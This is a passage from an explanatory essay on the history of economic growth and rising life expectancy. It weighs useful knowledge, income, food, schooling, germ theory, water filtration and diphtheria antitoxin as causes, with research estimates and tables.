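Mokyr accepts much of this. He argues that Britain's weak guilds, and a Parliament that could change the rules without violence, made it harder for people who lost from new technology to block it. But institutions alone don't explain the timing either. Parliament secured its power over the crown in 1688, more than a century before sustained growth began, and growth faded in the Dutch Republic despite its secure property rights and great wealth. Institutions gave people reasons to use knowledge, but they don't explain where it came from.

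The French study can't show how much national institutions mattered, because every city had the same national government. But cities with more subscribers grew faster both before and after the Revolution. Knowledge may have changed politics as well. *Knowledge Elites and Modernization*, by Squicciarini and Voigtländer, found that regions with more subscribers made stronger demands for mass education and democracy in the lists of grievances sent to the king in 1789.

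### Population and selection

The economist Oded Galor, in work with David Weil and others, explains the start of sustained growth through population. For most of history, better technology mainly produced more people, so income per person hardly rose. But more people also had more ideas, so technology gradually advanced faster. Eventually it changed so quickly that education became valuable, so parents had fewer children and schooled them for longer. Output then grew faster than population.

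In this theory, mass schooling is largely a result of technical progress, which fits schooling's small role in early industry. Useful knowledge is both a cause and a result of growth. The theory better explains why growth began at some point than why it began in Britain, since China had far more people. Mokyr also notes that birth rates fell after the Industrial Revolution, and that the link between this fall and technology is poorly understood.

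Gregory Clark comes closest to saying that people themselves changed. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he used wills to show that rich Englishmen around 1600 left about twice as many surviving children as poor ones. There wasn't room for all these children at the top, so many moved down into ordinary trades. Clark argues that they brought habits such as patience and hard work, passed on by upbringing or perhaps by genes, and that these habits spread through the population over centuries. As evidence of growing patience, he cites a fall in interest rates from about 10% in the Middle Ages to 4 or 5% by the eighteenth century. If he is right, useful knowledge grew because the population had changed, and the age of the human brain is weaker evidence about the cause of growth than it seems.

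However, interest rates also fall when lending becomes safer, and evidence from wills can't separate the effects of inherited traits from those of inherited money. Growth has also spread too fast for selection to explain. South Korea went from poverty to wealth in about two generations. Clark could reply that Koreans might have acquired the same traits over many centuries of settled farming, but they would then have had those traits long before their economy took off, so the traits alone wouldn't explain the timing.

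## How much of the rise in life expectancy came from knowledge, income or food

Useful knowledge seems to have been necessary for modern growth, but that doesn't settle why people now live twice as long. Knowledge may have lengthened lives directly, because people learned how to avoid and treat disease. Or it may have lengthened them only by raising incomes, which let people afford more food and better housing. In that case, anything else that made people rich would have lengthened their lives just as well.

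The dispute is mostly about infections. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) reports that infections caused 60% of deaths in England in 1848, and that the death rate from them had fallen by 95% by 1971. Infections mostly killed young children, so life expectancy rose more at birth than at later ages. Between 1841 and 1950, it rose by 30 years at birth but only half as much at age ten.

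### Food

The British physician Thomas McKeown argued in a series of papers, and then in *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976), that better food was the main cause of the decline in deaths. He ruled out medicine because deaths from tuberculosis had fallen by 80% before doctors had an effective treatment for it. He also thought that public health measures had come too late to explain much. That left better food, which helps people resist most bacterial infections.

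McKeown's view of early medicine holds up fairly well. Cutler and colleagues estimate that the diseases vaccines now prevent, excluding tuberculosis, account for only 3% of the fall in American mortality. Most of these diseases already caused few deaths when their vaccines arrived. But McKeown argued by elimination, which works only if the list of causes is complete and all but one have been ruled out. Historians such as Simon Szreter think he dismissed public health too quickly. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) write in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* that the evidence has since overturned his thesis.

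The economic historian Robert Fogel looked for more direct evidence about food. Calorie intake per person has grown by more than a third since the mid-eighteenth century, and people in most of Europe have become at least ten centimetres taller. Tall people die at lower rates than short people, and among people of the same height, the very thin and the very heavy die at higher rates than those in between. Fogel used these relationships to work out how far mortality should have fallen as people's heights and weights changed. He concluded that better nutrition explains nearly all of the fall in mortality from the late eighteenth century to the late nineteenth, and half of the fall over the following century.

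Height depends on disease as well as diet. A child with repeated diarrhoea may absorb less than 80% of what they eat, so cleaner water can make children taller without any extra food. Some of the gains that Fogel credits to nutrition may therefore have come from fewer infections.

Feeding programmes test the effect of food more directly. Preston's *Causes and Consequences of Mortality Declines in Less Developed Countries* (1980) describes programmes in Peru and Guatemala that significantly reduced child deaths but had little effect on children's growth. So extra food does save lives, but height may be a poor guide to how many. But mortality in the Guatemalan villages stayed very high, partly because the children kept catching infections.

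There are historical counterexamples too. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, English aristocrats lived no longer than everyone else, although they presumably ate better. Americans of the same period were well fed by European standards but didn't have lower mortality either. A defender of Fogel could reply that food began to matter only after plague and smallpox, which killed the well fed and the hungry alike, had receded. That is possible, but something other than food must then have caused these diseases to recede.

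It is unclear how much mortality fell before 1870. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield estimated from parish records that English life expectancy was about the same in 1820 as in 1600, with a low point around 1750. The rise after 1750 may therefore have been partly a recovery from an earlier fall.

### Why England made no gains from 1820 to 1870

English life expectancy stayed at about 41 during these fifty years of rapid growth, which suggests that higher incomes alone weren't enough to lengthen lives. Life expectancy seems to have stalled mainly because industry drew people into cities, where crowding and sewage spread disease. The statistician William Farr calculated that in 1841 life expectancy was about 45 in mostly rural Surrey, 37 in London and only 26 in Liverpool.

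With gaps that large, the national average can stand still even if conditions improve everywhere. Suppose 20% of people live in cities, with a life expectancy of 30, and the rest live in the countryside, with a life expectancy of 44. The average is about 41. Fifty years later, both figures have risen by four years, to 34 and 48, but half the population now lives in cities. The average is still 41. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether English cities and countryside improved by equal amounts.)

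Cutler and colleagues think urban disease was largely responsible, though historians still disagree about whether ordinary workers were eating better or worse in these decades. The episode shows that growth can damage health as well as improve it. But it isn't simple evidence that knowledge mattered more than income, since scientific and technical knowledge also grew quickly between 1820 and 1870. People had not yet worked out how to prevent disease in large cities, or had not yet acted on what they knew.

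### Preston's moving curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared the effect of income on life expectancy with that of all other factors. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. The relation at any one date, now called the *Preston curve*, rises steeply among poor countries and flattens out among rich ones.

Preston found that the curve had moved up, so people lived longer than before at the same income. If only income mattered, countries would have moved along the curve as they became richer, and the curve would not have shifted. China in 2000, for instance, had about the same income per person as the United States in the 1880s, but its life expectancy was about 72, which the United States reached only around 1970. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) note in *Disease and Development* that India in the late 1990s was about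 as poor as Britain in 1820, but had a life expectancy of 60, compared with about 40 in Britain then.

Preston estimated that world life expectancy rose by 12.2 years between 1938 and 1963. To divide up this gain, write $f_{38}$ and $f_{63}$ for the two curves and $Y_{38}$ and $Y_{63}$ for incomes at the two dates. The part that came from rising income is either

$$f_{38}(Y_{63}) - f_{38}(Y_{38}) \quad\text{or}\quad f_{63}(Y_{63}) - f_{63}(Y_{38})$$

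The first expression measures the effect of income growth along the old curve, and the second measures it along the new one. They give different answers because the curves aren't parallel, and there is no strong reason to prefer either. In both cases, the rest of the 12.2 years comes from the shift of the curve.

| Source of the gain | Using one curve (years) | Using the other (years) | Average share |
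| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising income | 2.5 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Upward shift of the curve | 9.7 | 10.9 | 84% |
| Total | 12.2 | 12.2 | 100% |

The 84% includes more than the contribution of knowledge, because the shift is a *residual*, meaning whatever remains after taking out the effect of income. The residual covers new drugs and insecticides, but also better schooling, foreign aid, and errors in the income figures, which were poor for the 1930s. A change in how countries share out their income could also move the curve, because an extra dollar lengthens a poor person's life more than a rich person's.

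The 16% doesn't isolate the effect of income either. Some countries became richer because of new technology, so part of the income effect came indirectly from knowledge. And some of the new health measures, such as sewers, could help only countries that could pay for them.

### Taking out literacy and food

Preston examined the residual in his 1980 paper on poor countries, which added literacy and calories to the comparison. He grouped countries by income and calories per person, so that countries in 1970 could be compared with countries that had similar incomes and food supplies in 1940. In all nine groups that had members in both years, average life expectancy was higher in 1970, by 8.7 years on average.

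For a fuller estimate, Preston fitted an equation to 36 countries in 1940 and used it to predict what life expectancy in poor countries would have been in 1970 if only income, literacy and calories had changed. Actual life expectancy was about 8.8 years higher than predicted. This unexplained shift accounts for half of the total gain of 17.6 years in these countries, much less than 84%. Calories had no statistically detectable effect, but Preston doubted that food was so unimportant. The calorie figures were probably less accurate than the others, so the equation may have attributed some of the effect of food to income and literacy.

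A second method, which looked only at changes within the 36 countries, gave an unexplained share of about 80% for the poor ones. Preston trusted this method less. Random errors in the data make income and literacy look less closely related to health than they are, so more of the gain is left unexplained, and these errors are usually worse in measured changes than in levels.

So for poor countries in the middle of the twentieth century, the residual was probably half or more of the gain. Preston's rough breakdown by cause of death fits this. About a third of the decline in mortality came from influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis. Poor countries had few effective measures against these diseases, and better living standards probably explain most of that decline. For many other diseases, including malaria and smallpox, cheap new spraying and vaccination methods seem to have been decisive.

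### A more direct test of medicine

Acemoglu and Johnson studied whether longer lives make countries richer, but their method also provides better evidence about medicine than a residual can. Penicillin, the insecticide DDT and other new products spread around the world from the 1940s. A country with a lot of malaria stood to gain more from DDT than one with none. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used each country's causes of death in about 1940, and the dates of the global breakthroughs, to predict how far its mortality would fall.

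Life expectancy after 1940 rose more in countries with larger predicted falls in mortality. The predictions were unrelated to changes before 1940, so these countries were probably not already improving faster. Rising income can't easily explain the result, because income per person grew more slowly in these countries than elsewhere, if anything. A 1% rise in life expectancy led to a population about 1.7 to 2% larger over the next 40 to 60 years, and total output didn't grow enough to keep up.

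Health and income, the two usual measures of progress, can therefore diverge even when new knowledge is the cause. Between 1960 and 2000, countries whose economies grew faster gained hardly more life expectancy than those whose economies grew slowly, which is a popular argument against income as a cause of better health. But if better health increased population and so held down income per person, this comparison would hide some of income's benefit to health, a problem that Cutler and colleagues acknowledge.

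### Heart disease and the case for knowledge

Cutler and colleagues reviewed the historical evidence in 2006. They think food and economic growth may have mattered a good deal from about 1750 to 1850, public health mattered more from the late nineteenth century, and medicine became important from the 1930s. They see one cause behind all three, writing that "knowledge, science and technology are the keys to any coherent explanation". They call this their best guess and admit that the evidence for many of the links is weak or missing.

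The strongest recent evidence for the role of knowledge concerns heart disease and strokes. Life expectancy in the United States rose by seven years between 1960 and 2000, and fewer deaths from these diseases accounted for 70% of that rise, or about five years. David Cutler compared the decline in deaths with the results of clinical trials, which show how much each treatment reduces deaths. He credited medical advances with up to two thirds of the decline, or a little over three years of life. Less smoking was the other main cause. Smoking rates halved after the US government's 1964 report on the dangers of tobacco, so knowledge probably helped there too, without any new treatment.

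Fogel disagreed, and as late as 2004 he credited doctors with making life more bearable but not with reducing mortality. That is hard to reconcile with the clinical trials. The timing of the decline also counts against a large role for income, since American mortality fell fastest after 1970, when typical household income was barely growing.

Calling knowledge the *ultimate* cause is partly a choice about how to assign credit. If harvests grew because farmers adopted better methods, then even the extra calories Fogel emphasises count as a result of knowledge. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute, and it doesn't imply that a lack of knowledge is the main problem in most countries today. In 2002 about 1.8 million people died of diarrhoeal diseases, nearly all of them in poor countries. A cheap mixture of sugar, salts and water can prevent most such deaths, so those patients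 needed access to a known treatment more than they needed further research.

### Schooling instead of income

Some of the apparent effect of income on health may be due to schooling. Educated people tend to earn more, and they may also be better at avoiding disease and using health services. Income and health would then rise together even if income had no effect on health.

Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, redrew the Preston curve for 174 countries between 1970 and 2010, using average years of schooling instead of income. The new curve was close to a straight line and hardly moved over the period. They interpret this to mean that better education explains most of the gain in life expectancy, leaving little for medical progress to explain.

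They also compared the two influences within countries over time. The table shows the average change in life expectancy, in standard deviations, when income or schooling rose by one standard deviation.

| What the equation includes | Income | Schooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each influence alone | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Both together | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Both, after removing changes common to all countries | 0.11 | 0.40 |

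In the last row, the effect of income is too small to distinguish from zero, but the effect of schooling is still clear. Young women's schooling had a large effect on child mortality, while income had no detectable effect. Reverse causation is also less of a worry with schooling than with income, because most adults left school decades before researchers measure their health.

But the last row also counts against the stronger claim that medicine explains little. Removing the changes common to all countries cuts the effect of schooling by more than half. Schooling and medicine both improved almost everywhere during these decades, so a curve based on schooling can stay still simply because schooling also picks up the effect of other changes over time, including better medicine. Lutz and Kebede themselves found that child deaths in the least educated countries fell faster after 1990 than schooling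 would predict, and they credit international health programmes.

In *Health, income, and the preston curve*, Prados de la Escosura (2023) repeated the exercise with data going back to 1870 and found that the schooling curve did move up, especially between 1913 and 1950. People with the same amount of schooling lived longer at later dates, presumably because there was more for them to learn or because doctors could do more for them.

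Education and medical knowledge may work best together. Before scientists understood germs, doctors' children died in infancy as often as other people's. In England, aristocrats began to outlive ordinary people only in the eighteenth century, when new ideas about health were spreading. Being educated or well connected gives little protection when nobody knows how to prevent or treat disease. This suggests that schooling lengthens lives largely by spreading useful knowledge. Schooling may also make people better at planning and reasoning, as Lutz and Kebede argue, but national averages can't separate the two effects.

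### Income's share since 1870

Prados de la Escosura also repeated Preston's original calculation for 112 countries over a much longer period. He first converted life expectancy, $x$, into an index:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\ln(85 - x)}{\ln 65}$$

The index gives more weight to gains at high life expectancies because he considered them harder to achieve. A rise from 30 to 40 years adds 0.05 to the index, while a rise from 70 to 80 adds 0.26. He then split each period's gain between income and a residual, which he attributed to medical knowledge.

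| Period | Income | Medical knowledge (residual) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1870–1913 | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1970–2015 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 1870–2015 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

The result for 1913 to 1950 is the most convincing because life expectancy improved much faster in those years than before, even though world income grew more slowly. Between 1929 and 1933, during the Great Depression, income per person fell by 3.2% a year while the index of life expectancy rose by 2.6% a year.

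The figure for 1950 to 1970 is hard to believe because it implies that medical knowledge contributed almost nothing just as antibiotics and insecticides were spreading through poor countries. The figure averages two calculations, as in Preston's method, and one of them puts the contribution of knowledge at about −7%. Prados de la Escosura gives a likely reason. The countries with fairly high incomes in 1950 were mostly in western Europe, North America and Australasia. By 1970 the countries at the same income were mostly in southern and eastern Europe and Latin America, where people had less schooling and less political freedom. The curve therefore compares different kinds of countries, and the residual includes the effect of those differences.

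Johan Mackenbach and Caspar Looman also found a large role for income in Europe after 1960. They suggested that treating heart disease costs much more than preventing infections, so richer countries benefited more. Lutz and Kebede object that this conclusion assumes income must explain whatever medical progress doesn't. McKeown had reasoned the same way about food.

No single percentage is therefore reliable, because the split depends on the period, how researchers measure a gain in life expectancy, and whether they count schooling separately. The estimates agree more closely on the early twentieth century, when life expectancy rose by many more years than rising income can explain. These gains could have happened without people becoming more able. Many poor countries gained decades of life expectancy within two generations by adopting methods that had taken much longer to develop elsewhere.

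### Are the gains slowing down?

In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that female life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. At that rate it would reach about 100 by the middle of this century, but recent work suggests that it won't.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied women in 23 rich countries. They calculated life expectancy by following the women born in each year over their lifetimes, with forecasts for those still alive, rather than by combining death rates from a single year. Among women born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast rise was 0.22 to 0.29 years across six methods, or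 37 to 52% slower.

Forecasts like these have been too low before. When the researchers tested the methods on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known, one widely used method was more than two years too low on average. But the most accurate method was off by only about four months, and it also predicts a slowdown.

Most of the slowdown in life expectancy gains doesn't depend on forecasts. In Switzerland, 54% of it comes from trends in deaths before age five, which are already known because the children studied have grown up. Rich countries have prevented nearly all the child deaths that used to hold down average life expectancy, so equally impressive medical advances would now add fewer years.

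A separate slowdown, which had more to do with older adults, began around 2011. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 European countries and the four nations of the United Kingdom. On average, life expectancy rose by 0.23 years per year from 1990 to 2011 but by only 0.15 from 2011 to 2019, mainly because deaths from heart disease and strokes fell more slowly. England's gains slowed the most, from 0.25 to 0.07 years per year, while Norway's increased slightly.

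Bonnet and colleagues studied 450 regions of western Europe and found that average gains in life expectancy roughly halved between the 1990s and 2018–19, with the sharpest slowdown in regions that were already behind. The regions with the highest life expectancy in each year kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. This is closer to the opposite of what one would expect if people were approaching a biological limit, because the longest-lived regions would then slow down first. The comparison somewhat overstates the leaders' progress, since a region that slows drops out of the leading group and a faster one replaces it. The regions that led in the 1990s did slow down. Still, the results show that further gains were possible with the knowledge available at the time.

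The slowdown was concentrated at ages 55 to 74. Among women of that age, the risk of dying fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. Researchers disagree about the causes. Steel and colleagues emphasise rising obesity and poor diets, which better drugs haven't fully offset. The review *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* links the stalled trends partly to cuts in public spending.

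The United States is another rich country that gets less out of existing knowledge than others do. Woolf (2026), in *US Life Expectancy and Increasing Mortality Rates*, reports that life expectancy there is lower than in other rich countries and that the gap has widened over time. His data end in 2023. In a Forbes Japan article, *米国の死亡率が低下 平均寿命は79歳、他の先進国との格差が縮小*, Cohen (2026) reports that American mortality has since fallen, life expectancy has reached 79 and the gap is narrowing.

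New discoveries could also speed up the gains again, particularly for cancer and dementia. Bonnet and colleagues point out that in the 1960s, after rich countries had brought most infections under control, many people thought there was little left to gain. Deaths from heart disease then fell by more than half.

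## What happened when people learned what caused disease

Preston's residual suggests that knowledge lengthened lives, but it can't show what people learned or how they used it. Researchers can study this more closely with *germ theory*, the idea that microscopic organisms cause many diseases, because some families and cities could use it sooner than others.

Before germ theory, most doctors blamed disease on miasma, or bad air from filth. This belief sometimes helped, since removing a stench often removed germs too. But it also wasted effort. In the 1870s and 1880s, many Americans feared that gas from their drains would make them ill, and builders fitted "stench traps" to keep it out.

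Louis Pasteur gave germ theory its first important support in the early 1860s, when he showed that microbes didn't grow in a broth protected from contaminated air. Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 and the one that causes cholera in 1883. By 1890 scientists had also found those that cause typhoid, pneumonia and diphtheria. *The Social and Medical Context of Child Mortality* (Preston and Haines, 1991) describes how slowly American doctors responded. In 1902, according to a leading New York health official, a large proportion of physicians still hadn't grasped the importance of Koch's discovery.

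### How a household turns beliefs into health

Mokyr and Stein (1996), in *Science, Health, and Household Technology*, treat a household as a small producer of health. It buys food, soap and fuel, and spends time on cooking, cleaning and nursing. Write $X$ for all of these and $f(X)$ for their true effect on the family's health. The household doesn't know $f$, so it acts as if the effect were

$$(A-\varepsilon)\,f(X)$$

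Here $A$ measures the best available knowledge. It is 1 if scientists understand the effect exactly, 0 if they know nothing about it, and negative if experts recommend something harmful, as seventeenth-century doctors did when they prescribed tobacco. $\varepsilon$ is the gap between that knowledge and what this household believes. It is usually positive, but it can be negative if a folk remedy or a religious rule about food works better than medical advice. Both terms can differ between goods.

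Suppose that boiling a baby's milk would cut its risk of death by 4 percentage points, and that its mother will do the extra work only if she expects a reduction of at least 1 point. If $A$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, she expects a reduction of only 0.4 points and doesn't boil the milk. If research then raises $A$ to 0.8 and she lags behind it by 0.3, she expects 2 points and starts boiling, even though her income and ability haven't changed. The baby gets the full 4-point reduction, because heat kills the germs regardless of how firmly she believes it will.

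Higher income can also improve health in this model, but only if people spend the extra money on things that are good for them. People wanted alcohol, tobacco and city life, but all three were unhealthy. Before the famine of the 1840s, the Irish were extremely poor but comparatively tall and healthy because they lived largely on potatoes.

The gap $\varepsilon$ closes slowly. A firm with outdated methods loses business to competitors, but a household faces no such pressure. A family also has too few children to learn much from its own experience. If better hygiene cut the risk of dying in childhood from 18% to 12%, a family with five children could expect 0.6 deaths instead of 0.9, a difference too small for parents to notice. Even experts could misread a single case. The German doctor Max Pettenkofer drank water infected with cholera to refute germ theory, and took his survival as evidence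 against it.

From the 1830s, reformers collected statistics showing that disease was more common among people living in dirt, crowding and poverty. But they didn't know why, so they could recommend little except getting rid of slums and poverty. Once germ theory explained the cause, they could recommend much cheaper steps, such as washing hands before preparing food, keeping flies off it and isolating the sick. In Mokyr's terms, germ theory gave household hygiene a wider "epistemic base", meaning people knew more about why it worked.

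The new habits still took a lot of work, and women did most of it. Before indoor plumbing, a bath meant carrying water in, heating it and carrying it out again. Magazines, schools, churches and middle-class volunteers promoted cleanliness partly as a social virtue, so many families probably adopted it without understanding germs.

The model is hard to test from what people buy because, as Mokyr and Stein acknowledge, a household that has learned something behaves just like one whose tastes have changed. A better test compares people who learned about germs early with people who learned late.

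### The children of doctors and teachers

Preston tried such a test with American data. In 1900 the United States was the richest country in the world, and its people were highly literate and very well fed. Yet 18% of its children died before the age of five. Preston and Haines (1991) point out in *Yesterday and Today* that, by the standards of about 1990, its income, literacy and food supply would have put it in the top quarter of countries, but its child mortality would have put it in the bottom quarter.

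Their explanation is that Americans lacked know-how more than resources. Their most striking evidence comes from the children of people who should have had that know-how first. The 1900 census asked women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive, so demographers could estimate child mortality by the parents' occupation in about 1895. Other data gave figures for 1925.

| Child mortality as a share of the national average | 1895 | 1925 |
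| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' children | 94% | 66% |
| Teachers' children | 100% | 64% |

Children in these families had no large survival advantage in 1895, even though teachers were educated and doctors were both educated and better paid than manual workers. Even doctors knew little then that would keep a child alive. By 1925, doctors and teachers both knew much more. Teachers had no medical training, so their children's gains probably came from things that any well-informed parent could do.

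The doctors' advantage also grew in absolute terms, so its relative growth wasn't just the result of a falling average risk. In 1895 their risk was 6% below an average of about 18%, a difference of roughly one percentage point. Even if the average risk had halved by 1925, an advantage of 34% would be about three points.

A more serious problem is that the doctors of 1925 were a different sort of people from earlier doctors. Around 1900 some medical schools took almost anyone, and doctors earned less on average than lawyers, surveyors and even college professors. The Flexner Report of 1910 called for fewer and better doctors, and the profession became more exclusive. This may explain some of the change, but it can't explain the gains of the teachers' children.

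Preston and Haines (1991), in *American Child Mortality Differentials in Comparative Perspective*, found that the children of English and Welsh professionals died at 62% of the average rate, compared with 94% for the children of American professionals. The English figure is from about 12 years later, when germ theory was better known. But English professionals were also further above the rest of the population in income and status than American professionals were, so money may have protected their children too.

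Preston and Haines found that unemployment among fathers raised child mortality, and that Black American children, whose families were mostly very poor, died at 144% of the national rate. But they argue that rising incomes can't have been the main cause of the later decline in child mortality. By the 1980s, child mortality in countries no richer than the United States had been in 1900 was only about a quarter of the American rate in 1900.

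### Two later tests

The method based on mothers' answers works only for years near 1900 and 1910, when the census asked the questions it needs. Hacker, Dribe and Helgertz, in *Wealth and Child Mortality in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, describe a newer method that follows couples from one census to the next. A young child who is in the household at one census and missing at the next has probably died.

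Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Li used this method in *Germ Theory at Home* (2023) to study doctors' children over nearly a century. They found that germ theory reduced child mortality in doctors' households by 1 to 2 percentage points, or 7 to 14%. Only doctors' households showed this gain, and differences in income or education didn't explain it.

In the study's current abstract, Feigenbaum and colleagues report clear reductions for two groups, the children of doctors and the children of parents with high socioeconomic status. They add that neither economic status nor education alone was enough for a family to use germ theory effectively at home. The earlier version made medical knowledge look sufficient, but the current one suggests that families could also benefit if they combined education with money and status.

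Both versions support Preston and Haines's main point, but the gain of 7 to 14% is much smaller than the change in the older figures. Teachers' children also did better by 1925 than the newer account would predict, since teachers were educated but not rich.

Dutch records show a different pattern. Demographers reconstructed the families of doctors who practised between 1850 and 1922, and compared about 8,300 of their children with 52,300 others. Before adjustment, 109 of every 1,000 doctors' children died in their first year, against 173 of the others. Babies in other elite or professional families were 40 to 70% more likely to die than doctors' babies, depending on how the researchers defined the group. But between the ages of one and five, the children of other professionals survived just as well as doctors' children.

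These comparisons combine children born before and after germ theory, so they can't show whether the theory caused the advantage. Letters and memoirs suggest that Dutch doctors strongly encouraged breastfeeding, which protects babies from contaminated food whether or not anyone knows about germs. That would fit an advantage limited to the first year of life. Dutch doctors may have started with more useful knowledge than American doctors, many of whom were poorly trained.

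### The dispute over city water

Although households could boil their own water, cities had to treat the supply to make it clean for everyone. In the early twentieth century, many American cities began filtering their water through sand. In 1908 Jersey City became the first in the country to disinfect its supply with chlorine, and most large American cities did the same within 20 years.

In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that clean water caused 43% of the fall in total mortality and 74% of the fall in infant mortality in 13 American cities between 1900 and 1936. Other economists widely cited these figures as evidence that public health drove the decline.

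Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Infant mortality in these cities fell by 79%. Filtration cut infant deaths by 11 to 12%, so it could account for at most about 15% of the fall in a city that built a filtration plant. Chlorination, sewage treatment and rules for clean milk didn't seem to contribute.

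Both teams compared cities that adopted a measure in different years. In simplified form, they fitted

$$\ln(\text{death rate}_{ct}) = a_c + w_t + \theta_c t + \beta F_{ct}$$

where $F_{ct}$ is 1 if city $c$ filtered its water in year $t$ and 0 otherwise. The term $a_c$ allows for permanent differences between cities, $w_t$ for changes that affected every city in the same year, and $\theta_c t$ for each city's own trend. The effect of filtration is $\beta$. If it is −0.13, for example, filtration cut the death rate by about 12%.

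The infant result fell mainly because of mistakes in the data. Of Cutler and Miller's 410 counts of infant deaths, 79 were wrong. Some were harmless slips, such as 865 deaths in Milwaukee instead of 856, but Cutler and Miller had also wrongly combined the figures for Black and white infants in nine cities. They accept these corrections.

The teams still disagree about total mortality, partly because nobody knows exactly how many people lived in each city between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time. The Bureau had assumed that each city was growing as it had between 1900 and 1910, but Detroit was growing much faster. The Bureau estimated Detroit's 1917 population at just over 600,000, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. The same number of deaths therefore produced a death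 rate of 1,894 per 100,000 with the Bureau's estimate and 1,405 with the straight-line estimate.

Cutler and Miller switched to the straight-line method for the years after 1917, and that change alone made Detroit's death rate appear to drop by about a quarter. Artificial drops like this can make filtration look more effective than it was.

| Version of the estimate | Effect of filtration on total deaths | Effect on infant deaths |
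| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutler and Miller's original (13 cities) | −15% | −35% |
| After correcting data errors | −12% | −12% |
| With straight-line population figures throughout | −8% | unaffected |
| Anderson and colleagues' own study (25 cities) | −1 to −3%, not distinguishable from zero | −11 to −12% |

The last row also reflects more cities, more years and a slightly different equation. In *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, Cutler and Miller (2020) settle on the estimate in the second row, which implies that clean water caused 38% of the fall in total mortality. Total mortality fell by about 30% in their cities, so a 12% cut is roughly two fifths of the fall, while an 8% cut would be only about a quarter.

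Cutler and Miller argue that neither method gives the true population, and that the estimates are uncertain enough to overlap. They also dispute the filtration dates. Philadelphia, for instance, opened its plants in stages between 1902 and 1909. Anderson's team dated filtration there to 1906, but the largest plant, which supplied most of the water, wasn't finished until 1909. When Cutler and Miller used Anderson's dates but counted any year with some filtration as a full year, the estimated effect rose from about 9% to 14%.

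Anderson's team has the better case on population. For example, the Bureau put Jersey City's population above 310,000 in 1917, but the 1920 census counted fewer than 300,000. Anderson and colleagues' reply, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), also shows that the larger estimate is fragile. Leaving out the separate trend for each city cuts the effect by more than half, even with Cutler and Miller's own data.

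The causes of death also make a very large effect hard to believe. In 1900 typhoid and diarrhoeal diseases together caused about 9% of deaths in the 25 cities, so eliminating both would have cut total mortality by only about 9%. Clean water could have cut it by 12% only if it also prevented many deaths from other causes, perhaps because people weakened by typhoid later died of pneumonia or tuberculosis. Some historians believe this happened in Chicago.

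The 2018 version of the 25-city study, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, found that filtration did cut typhoid deaths, by nearly 40%. It also reduced infant deaths, by 6 or 7% in the first year of filtration and by 17% after five years.

Averages can also hide benefits to particular groups. In *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, an NBER overview of their later work, the same economists report that chlorination cut Black infant mortality by 9% but had no visible effect on white infant mortality. White families may already have been better able to boil their water.

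Comparisons between cities also can't measure the effect of knowledge that spread everywhere at once. If parents across the country began washing their hands and boiling milk in the same years, the term $w_t$ would absorb the benefit. Germ theory could therefore have had large effects at home even though waterworks had small ones.

Anderson and colleagues suggest better living conditions and nutrition instead, but in a brief for the Cato Institute they call this "admittedly an educated guess". They reached it by ruling out other explanations, as McKeown did when he argued for food, and their list of alternatives leaves out household hygiene.

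### A cure for diphtheria

Diphtheria bacteria produce a toxin that can block a child's airway and damage the heart. In 1890 Emil von Behring found a treatment, the first effective drug against an infectious disease. He gave animals small doses of the toxin until their blood contained an *antitoxin* that neutralised it. Doctors could then inject serum from these animals, usually horses, into a sick child.

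At Boston City Hospital, 47% of diphtheria patients died in 1888 and 10% in 1899. The hospital may have admitted milder cases by then, but diphtheria deaths in the whole city also fell, from 18 per 10,000 people in 1894 to about 3 in 1898.

Massachusetts gave out antitoxin free from 1895 and recorded how many bottles went to each town. To measure the antitoxin's effect, Ager, Hansen and Lin (2024), in *Medical Technology and Life Expectancy*, calculated life expectancy in more than 250 of the state's towns and cities from about 1.6 million death certificates from 1880 to 1914.

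Towns with severe outbreaks ordered more antitoxin, so a simple comparison could make the drug look useless or even harmful. The economists instead used each town's diphtheria death rate before antitoxin arrived to predict how much it would gain, much as Acemoglu and Johnson did for whole countries. Towns with more to gain improved faster after antitoxin arrived, though they hadn't been improving faster in the 1880s. By this estimate, antitoxin explains 27% of the rise in life expectancy in Massachusetts from 1894 to 1914 and 17% of the fall in child mortality.

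These are large shares for a disease that caused only about 2% of American deaths in 1900. They are large partly because diphtheria mostly killed children, whose deaths weigh heavily on life expectancy. Preventing the disease's complications also reduced deaths that doctors had recorded under other causes. Still, towns with a lot of diphtheria probably had other childhood infections too, and if these also declined, some of the gain attributed to antitoxin could have come from that decline. The economists allowed for clean water, hospitals and earlier mortality, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

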